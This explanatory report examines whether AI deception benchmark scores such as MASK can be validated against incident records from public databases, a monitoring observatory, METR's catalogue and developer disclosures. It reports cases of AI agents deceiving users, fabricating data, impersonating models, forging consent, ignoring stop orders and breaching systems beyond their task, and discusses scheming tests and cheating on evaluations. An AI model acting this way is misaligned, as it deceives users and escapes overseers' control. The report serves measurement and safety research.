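# AI incident reports as an outcome measure for deception scores

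## What is a deception score, and what would it mean to validate one?

A deception score is a number from a test meant to show how often or how readily an AI model deceives. It describes a propensity, which is what the model tends to do in given circumstances, rather than what it is able to do. Companies that build large language models often publish these scores in a system card (or model card), the document in which they report a new model's tests and known behaviour. The definition of deception varies from test to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome, which excludes a model that is simply wrong.

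In August 2025 xAI, the company behind Grok, tied the release of its models to such a score. Its Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025) required a model to show "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK before deployment. The following week xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a rate of 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's reasoning that the MASK result did not pose serious concerns because people were expected to use the model for coding and not widely as a general assistant. In effect, xAI was forecasting that a model with a bad MASK score would not produce much harmful deception when used for coding. That forecast may well be right, but the score alone cannot show whether it is.

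Anyone who relies on a limit like this needs to know whether models that score worse also deceive more in real use. No published study appears to have compared models' deception scores with counts of recorded incidents. An incident is one event in which an AI system's behaviour caused, or could have caused, harm or a breach of instructions. The 2025 framework stated that xAI's models showed no high levels of "concerning propensities" in real-world settings, but gave no figures. The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) lists both incident databases and model evaluations as inputs to xAI's risk analysis, but includes no rule for checking one against the other. Its section on accepting risks contains no MASK figure.

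### Lying under pressure

A false answer is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so a test of lying has to establish what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduce such a test in *The MASK Benchmark* (short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). They argue that many tests presented as measures of honesty actually measure accuracy, so a model appears more honest merely because it knows more.

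Each of MASK's 1,500 items tests the model on a proposition that can be checked, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model gets a "pressure prompt", written by a person, that sets up a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal. The testers also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model identifies which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. A contradiction counts as a lie, but evasive responses and cases where the neutral answers conflict do not.

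Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% of items for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The published honesty score is one minus the lie rate, so evasion raises it. No model in the study's main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 of the 73 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score came from evading the question or having no stable belief.

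The MASK items also differ in whom the model would deceive. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of item. In one, the operator's instructions privately give the model some facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. Testers skip the belief questions for this type because the facts are already in the prompt. In another, a user asks the model to write disinformation. That user isn't deceived, though people who read the disinformation may be. An incident record that lists only deceived users would therefore correspond to only part of the MASK score.

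Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand to check their automated method, which agreed with the hand labels 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure on GPT-4o after it had answered and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases, which they describe as evidence of external validity. This is decent evidence that the method identifies answers the model will later report as lies, but both checks used answers given inside the test, so neither shows how the model behaves with real users.

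Smith and colleagues raise a deeper objection, using an item from MASK. A model told to play a deceptive character may be following a script without intending to make anyone believe anything. They also show that a prompt can sometimes change what the model appears to believe, in which case a statement that looks like a lie is better described as honest.

xAI has since changed its grading to deal with role-play. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, gives results on "MASK-Rectified", a version that does not count a response as a lie when the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. Grok 4.6 scored 1.90% and its predecessor, Grok 4.5, scored 0.67%. On a set of a thousand items that would be 19 lies against 7. Five days after publication xAI issued a revision with, among other things, a corrected MASK result. The entry has no figure under the original rule, so nobody outside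 the company can tell how much of the distance from Grok 2's 63.0% reflects a more honest model and how much reflects the new way of counting. Anthropic's recent models also score well: according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the company's system card, Claude Mythos Preview reached a MASK honesty rate of 95.4%, against 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would be a mistake to put these numbers in one column with xAI's.

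### Covert action in staged tasks

MASK is deliberately restricted to explicit falsehoods, but a model working as an agent, using tools and files, can mislead people without stating anything false. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published results from tests for such conduct. The tests concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the user or developer. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, the researchers ran models through dozens of scenarios and used "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, as a measurable stand-in for scheming. They observed covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

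In a typical test of this type, the testers build an artificial workplace with documents, tools and an assignment, and include something that gives the model a reason to hide what it is doing. Suppose the assignment is to write a safety summary, and one file records a failed inspection that would delay the project. The testers run the scenario many times, and a grader checks the record of each run to see whether the model read the file and then left the failure out. The score is the fraction of runs with a covert action. It depends heavily on the scenarios. A rate of 5% describes the model's behavior in situations the testers designed, which real users may encounter very rarely or every day.

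In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for deception using prompts that didn't reward false answers. They gave the models logic puzzles about whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. The "deceptive intention" score compares success on equally hard puzzles with different correct answers, to detect a consistent lean toward one answer. The "deceptive behaviour" score is the probability that a model gets a long puzzle wrong while correctly answering a simpler question about it in the same conversation. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score can confirm deception alone, since a lean may come from a mistaken belief and an inconsistency from guessing, but they treat high values on both as strong evidence. That seems too generous, because a model that falls back on a rule of thumb for long chains could lean toward one answer and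 contradict its own easy answers without intending to mislead anybody.

All of these scores come from artificial settings, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reports that Apollo considered its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of limited use for this reason. OpenAI itself wrote in a change log to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

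### Checking a score against an outcome

Psychologists faced the same problem with hiring tests long ago. An employer who gives applicants an aptitude test wants to know whether high scorers turn out to be better workers, which requires some measure of their work. This measure is called the outcome criterion, meaning the real-world result used to check a score. A test has predictive validity to the extent that its scores predict outcomes observed later.

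For deception scores, a study of this sort would record each model's score at release and then count how often each model deceived people over, say, the next six months. The score has to come first because a developer who tests a model after complaints may already have retrained it. The configuration also matters because a score for a model tested without its deployed instructions could miss their effect. xAI tells its deployed models in their standing instructions not to deceive the user, and when Ren and colleagues added a short instruction of this kind to two small Llama models, the models' honesty scores rose by 12.2% and 8.8%.

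Researchers usually summarize such a study with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1. It is positive when models with above-average scores tend to have above-average outcomes, negative when they tend to have below-average outcomes, and near zero when scores and outcomes have little or no straight-line relationship. Ren and colleagues used a rank-based version to compare the computing power spent on training 27 models with their MASK results. Computing power had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more of it tended to know more and lie more. A validation study would instead correlate the models' MASK results with their deception in use. Even a high correlation would only justify ranking models by their scores. Defending a limit of one in two would also require knowing how much deception in use goes with that score.

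A validation result can be no better than the outcome measure it relies on. An outcome measure is deficient if it omits part of what matters. For example, if a coding agent falsely claims to have run tests and the program happens to work, no user complains and the deception isn't counted as an incident. An outcome measure is contaminated if it includes things that don't belong, such as an honest mistake that an angry customer describes as a lie.

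Deception tests can also contaminate the incident data they are compared with. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI incidents and hazards. One of its entries, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models*, consists of more than two dozen articles about the laboratory tests of September 2025. The monitor classes the entry as a hazard because no harm had occurred. But a researcher who searched for "deception" and counted every hit would count this coverage against the tested models, and would then be correlating deception scores with press reports about the tests that produced them.

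Random error in either measure does a different sort of damage, and here there is a formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences between models rather than from chance. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the true correlation between a score and deception in use is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.8 for the score and 0.2 for the incident count. A study would on average find a correlation of only 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.24. A reader might conclude that the score is nearly worthless, even though the drop is mostly due to the count's low reliability. The OECD entry shows how such noise arises. On 18 September 2025, TechCrunch and Yahoo! Finance ran the same headline about OpenAI's research, but the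 monitor labelled the TechCrunch article a hazard and the Yahoo! Finance article "complementary information".

The score itself may also be unreliable. When most new models score within a few points of zero, much of the difference between them can come from which items the test happens to include.

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors are random. If a record captures more incidents for popular models, year after year, its counts may be highly reliable in the technical sense and still say little about deception. For that kind of error it helps to write out what a count consists of:

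expected recorded count = exposure × true deception rate × recording share + errors recorded as deception

Exposure is the amount of use in which the model could have deceived, for example one million sessions. The true deception rate is how often it does so, perhaps once in 10,000 sessions, which makes 100 deceptions. The recording share is the fraction of these that end up in the record; if it is 2%, the record will hold two of them on average. xAI itself observes that the private nature of most AI use limits what outside reporting can pick up. The last term covers events in which the model was merely wrong and somebody recorded a deception, say one case in the same period. The expected count is then three. (It is an average, so the actual number could easily be one or six.)

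A deception score should predict the true deception rate, but the other quantities can obscure it. In the invented example below, Model B deceives twice as often per session as Model A but is used a tenth as much.

| | Exposure (sessions) | True deception rate | Recording share | Errors recorded as deception | Expected count | Count per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
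| Model B | 100,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Model B, half as well recorded | 100,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |

By raw counts, Model A looks six times worse than Model B. Dividing by exposure correctly ranks Model B as more deceptive, although the recorded errors reduce the ratio between them from 2:1 to 5:3. If the record also includes only 1% of Model B's deceptions but 2% of Model A's, the difference disappears, and a test that correctly scored Model B as more deceptive would appear to have failed.

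## What do public incident databases record about deceptive AI behaviour?

To fill in that table with real data, a researcher would need a count of recorded deceptions for each model. Three public collections of AI incidents seem like natural sources for these counts.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by deployed AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and staff also look for cases. All reports of the same event share one incident number. The database's stated purpose is to help people learn from failures, as similar databases do in aviation and computer security. That is a different purpose from measuring how often a particular product fails.

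The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect articles from Event Registry, a news-data service, and group those that cover the same event. The software also generates the summaries and labels.

According to *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity of harm. It adds no events of its own, so if the tracker and the database both show a rise in some kind of failure, that is only one piece of evidence.

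| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters an incident | Staff, from public submissions and their own searches | Software, from news articles | Nobody; it reuses the AI Incident Database |
| What qualifies | Harm or near harm from a deployed AI system | Actual harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Unit | One event, with one or more reports | One event, with one or more articles | Same as the AI Incident Database |
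| Size | IDs up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | Depends on the AI Incident Database |
| Model and version | Sometimes; the tag can be generic | Not among the labels | Only if the underlying reports give them |
| Intent to deceive | Roundups group entries by type of harm | Not among the labels, which cover harm, severity and task | At most a language model's reading of the same reports |

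The OECD's list is more than ten times as long as the AI Incident Database's, but its length is weak evidence about deception. For example, the newest OECD entry in early December was a lawsuit in which a Dutch company accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on the company's product data without permission.

Missing model names are a bigger obstacle to a validation study. A deception score applies to one version of a model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview have different MASK results, so a researcher can't match an incident filed under "Claude" to either of them. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 108 IDs that the database added from November 2025 to January 2026, and the roundups for February to April and May to July list another 109 and 148. Only five of these 365 titles identify a version of a language model: three involve GPT-4o, one Claude Opus 4.6 and one Claude Mythos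 Preview. The full entries may hold more detail, but their tags can also be very broad. The AI Incident Database's page *Enterprise AI systems* uses that phrase as the "implicated system" for a recruiting tool that Amazon built in the 2010s.

### How many entries are about a model deceiving someone?

Going by their titles, none of the 365 is about a model deceiving its own user. Five come close.

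In Incident 1373, a coding agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library. The post was a public attempt to pressure him. In Incident 1393, the customer-service bot of the retailer Woolworths told callers anecdotes about an "angry mother". If the bot presented the mother as its own, the claim was false, though perhaps nobody was supposed to believe it. In Incident 1542, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, disobeyed a Meta employee by trying to delete her emails after she had told it to stop. The other two incidents happened during developers' own tests. OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Incident 1604), and Claude Mythos Preview posted details of a security exploit on public websites (Incident 1613).

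Even if all five count, they make up 1.4% of the new entries, and three of their titles don't identify the underlying model. Titles are a weak basis for a count, because an entry about a deleted database may include a false account that the agent gave afterwards. Finding such cases would require reading all the reports.

Deception by people using AI is far more common in the lists than deception by AI systems themselves. Of the 148 entries for May to July, Atherton puts 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence operations, together more than a third. In one typical case (Incident 1532), fraudsters used a fake video of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, in a cryptocurrency scam that cost an elderly person in Ontario nearly a million dollars. A keyword search for "fake" or "deceptive" would therefore mostly measure how often criminals use image and voice generators.

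Incident 1828, a November 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, involves deceptive conduct by AI agents. In late October, agents run by the safety-testing company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI did not name the models or their developers because it had not independently verified which ones were involved, so nobody can currently count the incident for or against any model's deception score.

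The number of entries also depends on what the staff choose to research. Fifteen of the 148 entries for May to July concern manipulated media in Kosovo politics and public life. Atherton explains that reports about the country's election led him to search its local press and work backwards in time, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. Similarly, if a staff member spent a month looking for false claims by one company's coding agent, that company's count would rise even if the agent had not changed. Many entries are also added long after the event. The batch that ended in January 2026 includes an incident from 2020. The database records the date of each event, so researchers can order incidents correctly, but counts for the most recent months will always be too low.

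### What counts as one incident?

The worked example earlier counted sessions in which a model deceived someone. The databases use much looser units. In the AI Incident Database, one ID covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned, and another covers a folder of family photographs that Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted. Waymo's robotaxis have one ID for passing stopped school buses at least 19 times, while two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart have separate IDs. A count of these IDs doesn't work as the numerator of a per-session rate, though assigning one ID per news story does keep an archive readable.

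The problem is worse in the OECD's monitor. In March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published a study documenting nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people. The monitor recorded news of the study as one incident, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. In August the Centre announced more than 300 further cases for July, which the monitor also recorded as one incident, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). About a thousand cases therefore count as two incidents, the same as two unrelated chatbot failures reported separately in the news.

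Counting articles would not fix this. Seven of the 15 articles in the March entry come from Greek outlets, which reflects Greek press coverage rather than the models' behaviour. Article dates are also a poor guide to when incidents happened. All 15 articles appeared on 27 and 28 March, but the events they describe go back to October. A researcher who used the article dates would place an October incident after the February release of Claude Opus 4.6, which could not have caused it.

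### How the Loss of Control Observatory collects its cases

The study behind those headlines is the closest thing to a public record designed for this kind of behaviour. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that databases built on the news favour novel or emotive stories with measurable harm, and so miss technical incidents in which nobody was badly hurt. With funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, they built a system, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, that collects evidence directly from users by searching X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which people share what an AI system wrote or did.

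The search collects posts that mention AI, contain either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The image or link is meant to provide evidence beyond the user's word. Shared chats tend to be long, and users can't doctor them because the AI company hosts them. Screenshots are easier to fake, but they can show what an agent did in a programmer's terminal, where there is no chat to share.

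| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that match the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Reports left after a first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Reports with credible evidence | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

A cheap language model first screens the posts, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads each remaining post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose this model because its scores agreed best with those of two human experts on a small sample. This means that one of the models being monitored scores reports about itself and its competitors. Posts that score 5 or more go forward unless they describe an experiment.

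The last step merges reports of the same event. A program first groups posts with similar wording. It then merges groups with similar enough text if they involve the same product (such as "Claude") and the same kind of action (such as "deleted data") within 60 days. The researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They acknowledge that the method can miss duplicates or merge separate events. Merging separate events matters more for comparing models, because a popular product that fails many users in the same way is most likely to have its incidents merged.

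Most of the 698 incidents (516) scored 5, the lowest passing score, which the researchers give when the evidence is clear but incomplete, the behaviour is minor, or there is some doubt about the report. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8, and none scored 9. A researcher who counted only incidents scoring 7 or higher would have 30 across five months and all models on the market.

### How many of the 698 are deceptions?

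Shaffer Shane and colleagues also require scheming to be covert, but they count "scheming-related" incidents, a wider category. An incident can qualify if the system acted against its user's wishes without hiding anything, or if it hid something without pursuing a goal of its own. The only incident to score 8 is the Matplotlib case, in which the agent published its attack where anyone could read it. In two other incidents, the users knew that the agent had ignored them. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop, and the other sent code straight to a live product despite explicit instructions not to.

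Other incidents are the kind that a deception score should predict. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, told a user that it had saved some files and confirmed this twice when asked to check, but it had not saved them. A coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug and then invented data to make the fix look real, "so you'd stop being angry". An agent running on the Chinese model Kimi could not start Claude Opus as its user had asked, so it pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Over several months, Grok told a user that human teams were handling the user's edits to an online encyclopedia, and it described review queues and ticket numbers. None of these existed. In most of the deceptions that the researchers found, a system similarly claimed work that it had not done.

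The totals by score don't separate these cases from open disobedience, so 698 is not a count of deceptions, and getting one would require going back through the incidents. Even that count would be a poor match for some deception tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no cases of a model deliberately underperforming on a test or pretending to be better aligned during training, and they point out that these behaviours only make sense in tests and training. Scores for either behaviour therefore can't be checked against this record, even if the record improves.

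The Observatory and the AI Incident Database both include the Matplotlib post, what appears to be the same email deletion, an agent that destroyed a teaching website's infrastructure, another that wiped a user's entire drive, and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. None of the four lies described above appears among the database's 365 titles. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that the database contained only a small fraction of their incidents. The Observatory is therefore the better place to look for deception, although a researcher would have to sort its entries first.

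### Why did the count rise?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents between 12 October and 12 November 2025 and 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026, 4.9 times as many. This increase was the result that made the news. The daily average rose from 2.0 to 10.0. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the probability of a difference this large would be far below one in a billion.

The researchers checked whether people were just posting more by looking at two other counts over the same months. Reports that passed the first screening rose from about 31,000 to 53,000, a factor of 1.7. Posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. The share of screened reports with credible evidence rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. An increase in general complaints about AI therefore can't account for the whole rise.

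The increase could still have other causes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention more capable models, wider use of AI agents and changes in what people report, as well as a change in the models' propensities. OpenClaw and new models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI came out during the five months, and many of the models were designed to work as agents. If, hypothetically, the use of agents grew two and a half times and their users became twice as likely to post about a failure, the count would rise fivefold even if every model behaved as before. The 1.7-fold comparison does little to rule this out, because nearly all the posts behind it lacked credible evidence of misbehaviour, and it doesn't measure how much people used agents.

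Later figures make it harder to believe that the counts simply reflect worsening models. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Centre's August announcement, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. Newspapers elsewhere correctly reported that the number had nearly doubled, but this mostly returned the count to its spring level. The same report puts the previous peak, in March, at 10.5 incidents a day, and the monthly totals work out at 5.3 a day for June and 9.9 for July. The rate then rose slightly above the March peak, to 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August. If the count followed propensity, the models in use would have become about half as prone to misbehave between March and June, then twice as prone again within a month. This isn't impossible, since developers release models often, but changes in how people used agents or in what they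 posted seem more likely.

Like the earlier cases, the new ones include both clear deception and behaviour that may not be deceptive. IT之家 describes agents that inserted forged user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, and one that imitated its user's writing style to fake an order to delete a source code directory. Both are clearly deceptive. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that, without its user's knowledge, removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia so that the user could have the place. The agent later apologised. The stranger lost out, but it's unclear whether the agent told anyone anything false.

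Press accounts disagree about the period that the running total covers. The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August. Eastern Eye and the headline in IT之家 attribute more than 1,600 to 2026 alone, but the IT之家 article itself gives only the end date. The study's own data start in October 2025. The total would average about 230 incidents a month if it covers only 2026, and about 170 if it starts in October. The monthly counts are compatible with either period, so they are safer to use than the total.

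For a validation study, the comparison between models matters more than the trend, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues state that their method "cannot determine the relative propensities of models to scheme". They have no figure for how much each model is used, and posts on X can't supply one. The posts also don't come from a cross-section of users. According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, so a model popular with programmers would collect more reports than an equally deceptive one that people mostly use for homework.

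## What do developers disclose, and what does the law make them report?

Posts on X and news stories mostly come from people who saw only their own side of a session. Developers, by contrast, keep logs of what their agents did, know which version of a model was running, and can often read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They also run models internally that nobody else can use yet. If developers published everything they found, researchers would learn of incidents that no user noticed and would know which model caused them.

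Developers disclose some incidents in system cards, which often describe episodes of misbehaviour alongside test scores. They also publish posts about individual incidents, as well as risk reports, in which they assess the dangers of their models and may admit to things that went wrong.

Risk reports are the least useful of these for counting deceptions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several failures from Anthropic's August 2026 report, such as training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run and letting unrestricted agents reach sensitive resources without monitoring. These are mistakes by the company rather than deceptions by a model. Anthropic also refers to two internal models only as Model 1 and Model 2, so nobody can look up a deception score under those names.

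### What does METR's catalogue contain?

METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, has collected many of the published episodes in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. As of June 2026, the list had 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR gathered them for its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

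| Source | Incidents | Models |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | Models that companies shared with METR |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | 13 for Claude Mythos Preview, 7 for Claude Opus 4.7, 1 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI models |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 | Withheld |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) scores each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done, such as lying to users, discouraging them from looking into a falsehood, or erasing evidence.

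Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both, so deception is far more common in the catalogue than in the AI Incident Database. In five of METR's cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. The agent never effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the cases.

Each scale has four tiers, which depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, including seven incidents of its own. For deception, this placement depends on how hard the conduct would have been to discover. The scale therefore measures how skilfully an agent concealed something, while a deception score measures how often a model deceives. Averaging the grades would rank a model that deceives rarely but skilfully as worse than one that tells clumsy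 lies every day, even if their deception scores had correctly predicted which model deceives more often.

METR's list leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. This is the right choice if the list is used as an outcome measure, because it keeps the deception tests themselves out of the count. But the 18 cases from METR's evaluations are attempts to cheat on tests of ability, so they can't show how a model behaves with customers. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and picked the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review, so 18 is not the total number of such attempts.

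### Why does the most candid developer look worst?

In public documents, METR found 21 incidents involving Anthropic, three involving OpenAI, and none involving any other developer. Ranking developers by these counts alone would tie xAI for the best record, even though its Grok Code Fast 1 did poorly on MASK.

The more natural explanation is that Anthropic describes more of its incidents. METR had an AI agent search public documents and included every individual incident that the documents described in enough detail. The list can therefore include a dozen incidents from a company that writes three pages about its model's misbehaviour, and none from one that writes only "we observed occasional deceptive behaviour".

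The same thing can happen with two models from one company. Claude Mythos Preview scored better for honesty on MASK than Claude Opus 4.6, but METR's catalogue lists 13 incidents from system cards for Mythos Preview and one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have written up more cases for Mythos Preview or given it longer and harder tasks, and either would produce these counts even if MASK ranked the two models correctly.

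A developer's candour affects the recording share in the earlier formula, which is the fraction of a model's deceptions that reach the record. Suppose two developers' models get the same amount of use. The first developer's models deceive people 1,000 times, and it publishes 2% of the cases, or 20. The second's deceive people 3,000 times, and it publishes 0.2%, or six. By published incidents, the first developer would look more than three times worse, even though its models deceive people a third as often. Better monitoring also raises the recording share, because a company can only publish the cases it catches.

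If customers or regulators started to use such a ranking, each company would have a reason to describe fewer incidents, and the most open companies would have the most to gain from stopping. The count would then become an even worse measure of deception.

System cards also come out too early to test whether deception scores predict incidents. A developer publishes the card when it releases the model, so the incidents in it happened before or during the tests that produced the scores. Testing prediction would require incidents from the months after release, which are harder to find. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, OpenAI admitted that it often waited until it had several cases to report together, or put them in a newer model's system card. It called its past disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

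The two anonymous cases are a smaller loss, but a researcher can't use either without guessing which company and which of its models was responsible. Both cases came from companies that took part in METR's assessment, so at most a handful of developers could be responsible.

### How does OpenAI choose what to publish?

In September 2026, OpenAI tried to make its disclosures more regular by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, employees can flag a possible incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. OpenAI intends to publish sooner than before, even when it can't yet explain what happened.

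Some of the six cases clearly involve deception, such as models hiding mistakes from users. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an October 2025 test of whether a model could cite public data. When the model couldn't find what it needed, it uploaded its own file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite it as a source. In another case, an unreleased model wrote instructions during training telling an agent to ignore OpenAI and conceal its cheating. Other cases are closer to overreach. In April 2026, a group of agents was supposed to complete a workbook using only local files, but one of them put the files on the public internet so that the others could get them. The agents broke a rule, but nothing in the account suggests that they misled anyone.

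OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual instances and do not show how often misalignment occurs. It also describes them as an initial set, not a full account of the cases it knows about. A researcher who entered "6" in OpenAI's row would therefore be using the number in a way the company has warned against.

An earlier decision shows why the selection matters. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known about it. According to CNA, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Leaving out repeats is sensible if the aim is to warn other developers about new kinds of failure, but a rate has to count them. If a model tells the same lie to 500 users and its developer publishes only the first case, the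 record will show one incident, the same as for a model that lied once.

OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Its record of disclosed incidents therefore depends partly on whether outsiders notice them.

The new framework also complicates comparisons over time. If it works as intended, OpenAI will publish more incidents after September 2026 than before. Its later models will seem more deceptive than its earlier ones unless researchers adjust for the change, and they have no obvious way to estimate its effect. OpenAI says no industry-wide standard exists for what developers should disclose, and it hopes its framework will be a first step towards one. A common standard would help more than a better one at a single company, because comparing developers requires similar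 disclosure rules.

### How late can a disclosure be?

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

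The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Nobody noticed the breach for almost two months. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but the company took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. Staff there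 first saw the message the following afternoon. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days between the breach and the email.

The public learned of the breach later still, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it about a week after OpenAI published its six reports on 16 September. Those reports did not include this case. Tom's Hardware attributes the omission to the framework's "Slow Track", which is for incidents that affect third parties. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese says the investigation will also look at why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. The incident might never have been recorded if OpenAI had not reviewed its old runs.

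Delays this long would cause a study with a short follow-up to miss incidents. A researcher who counted incidents from March to August and stopped on 31 August would have missed this one, even though it happened in June. Waiting another six months before counting would catch such incidents, as long as all developers eventually disclose them. Any fixed cut-off still favours slower developers, though, because delays vary between companies and between types of incident. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened.

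Researchers couldn't use the Medicare case to check a deception score. The agent ran on an internal model without a public model's usual safeguards, and the AI Incident Database entry (Incident 1707) names OpenAI but not the model. The published accounts also describe overreach, since the agent got around blocks, but they don't mention any attempt to deceive people about it.

### What must developers report in California?

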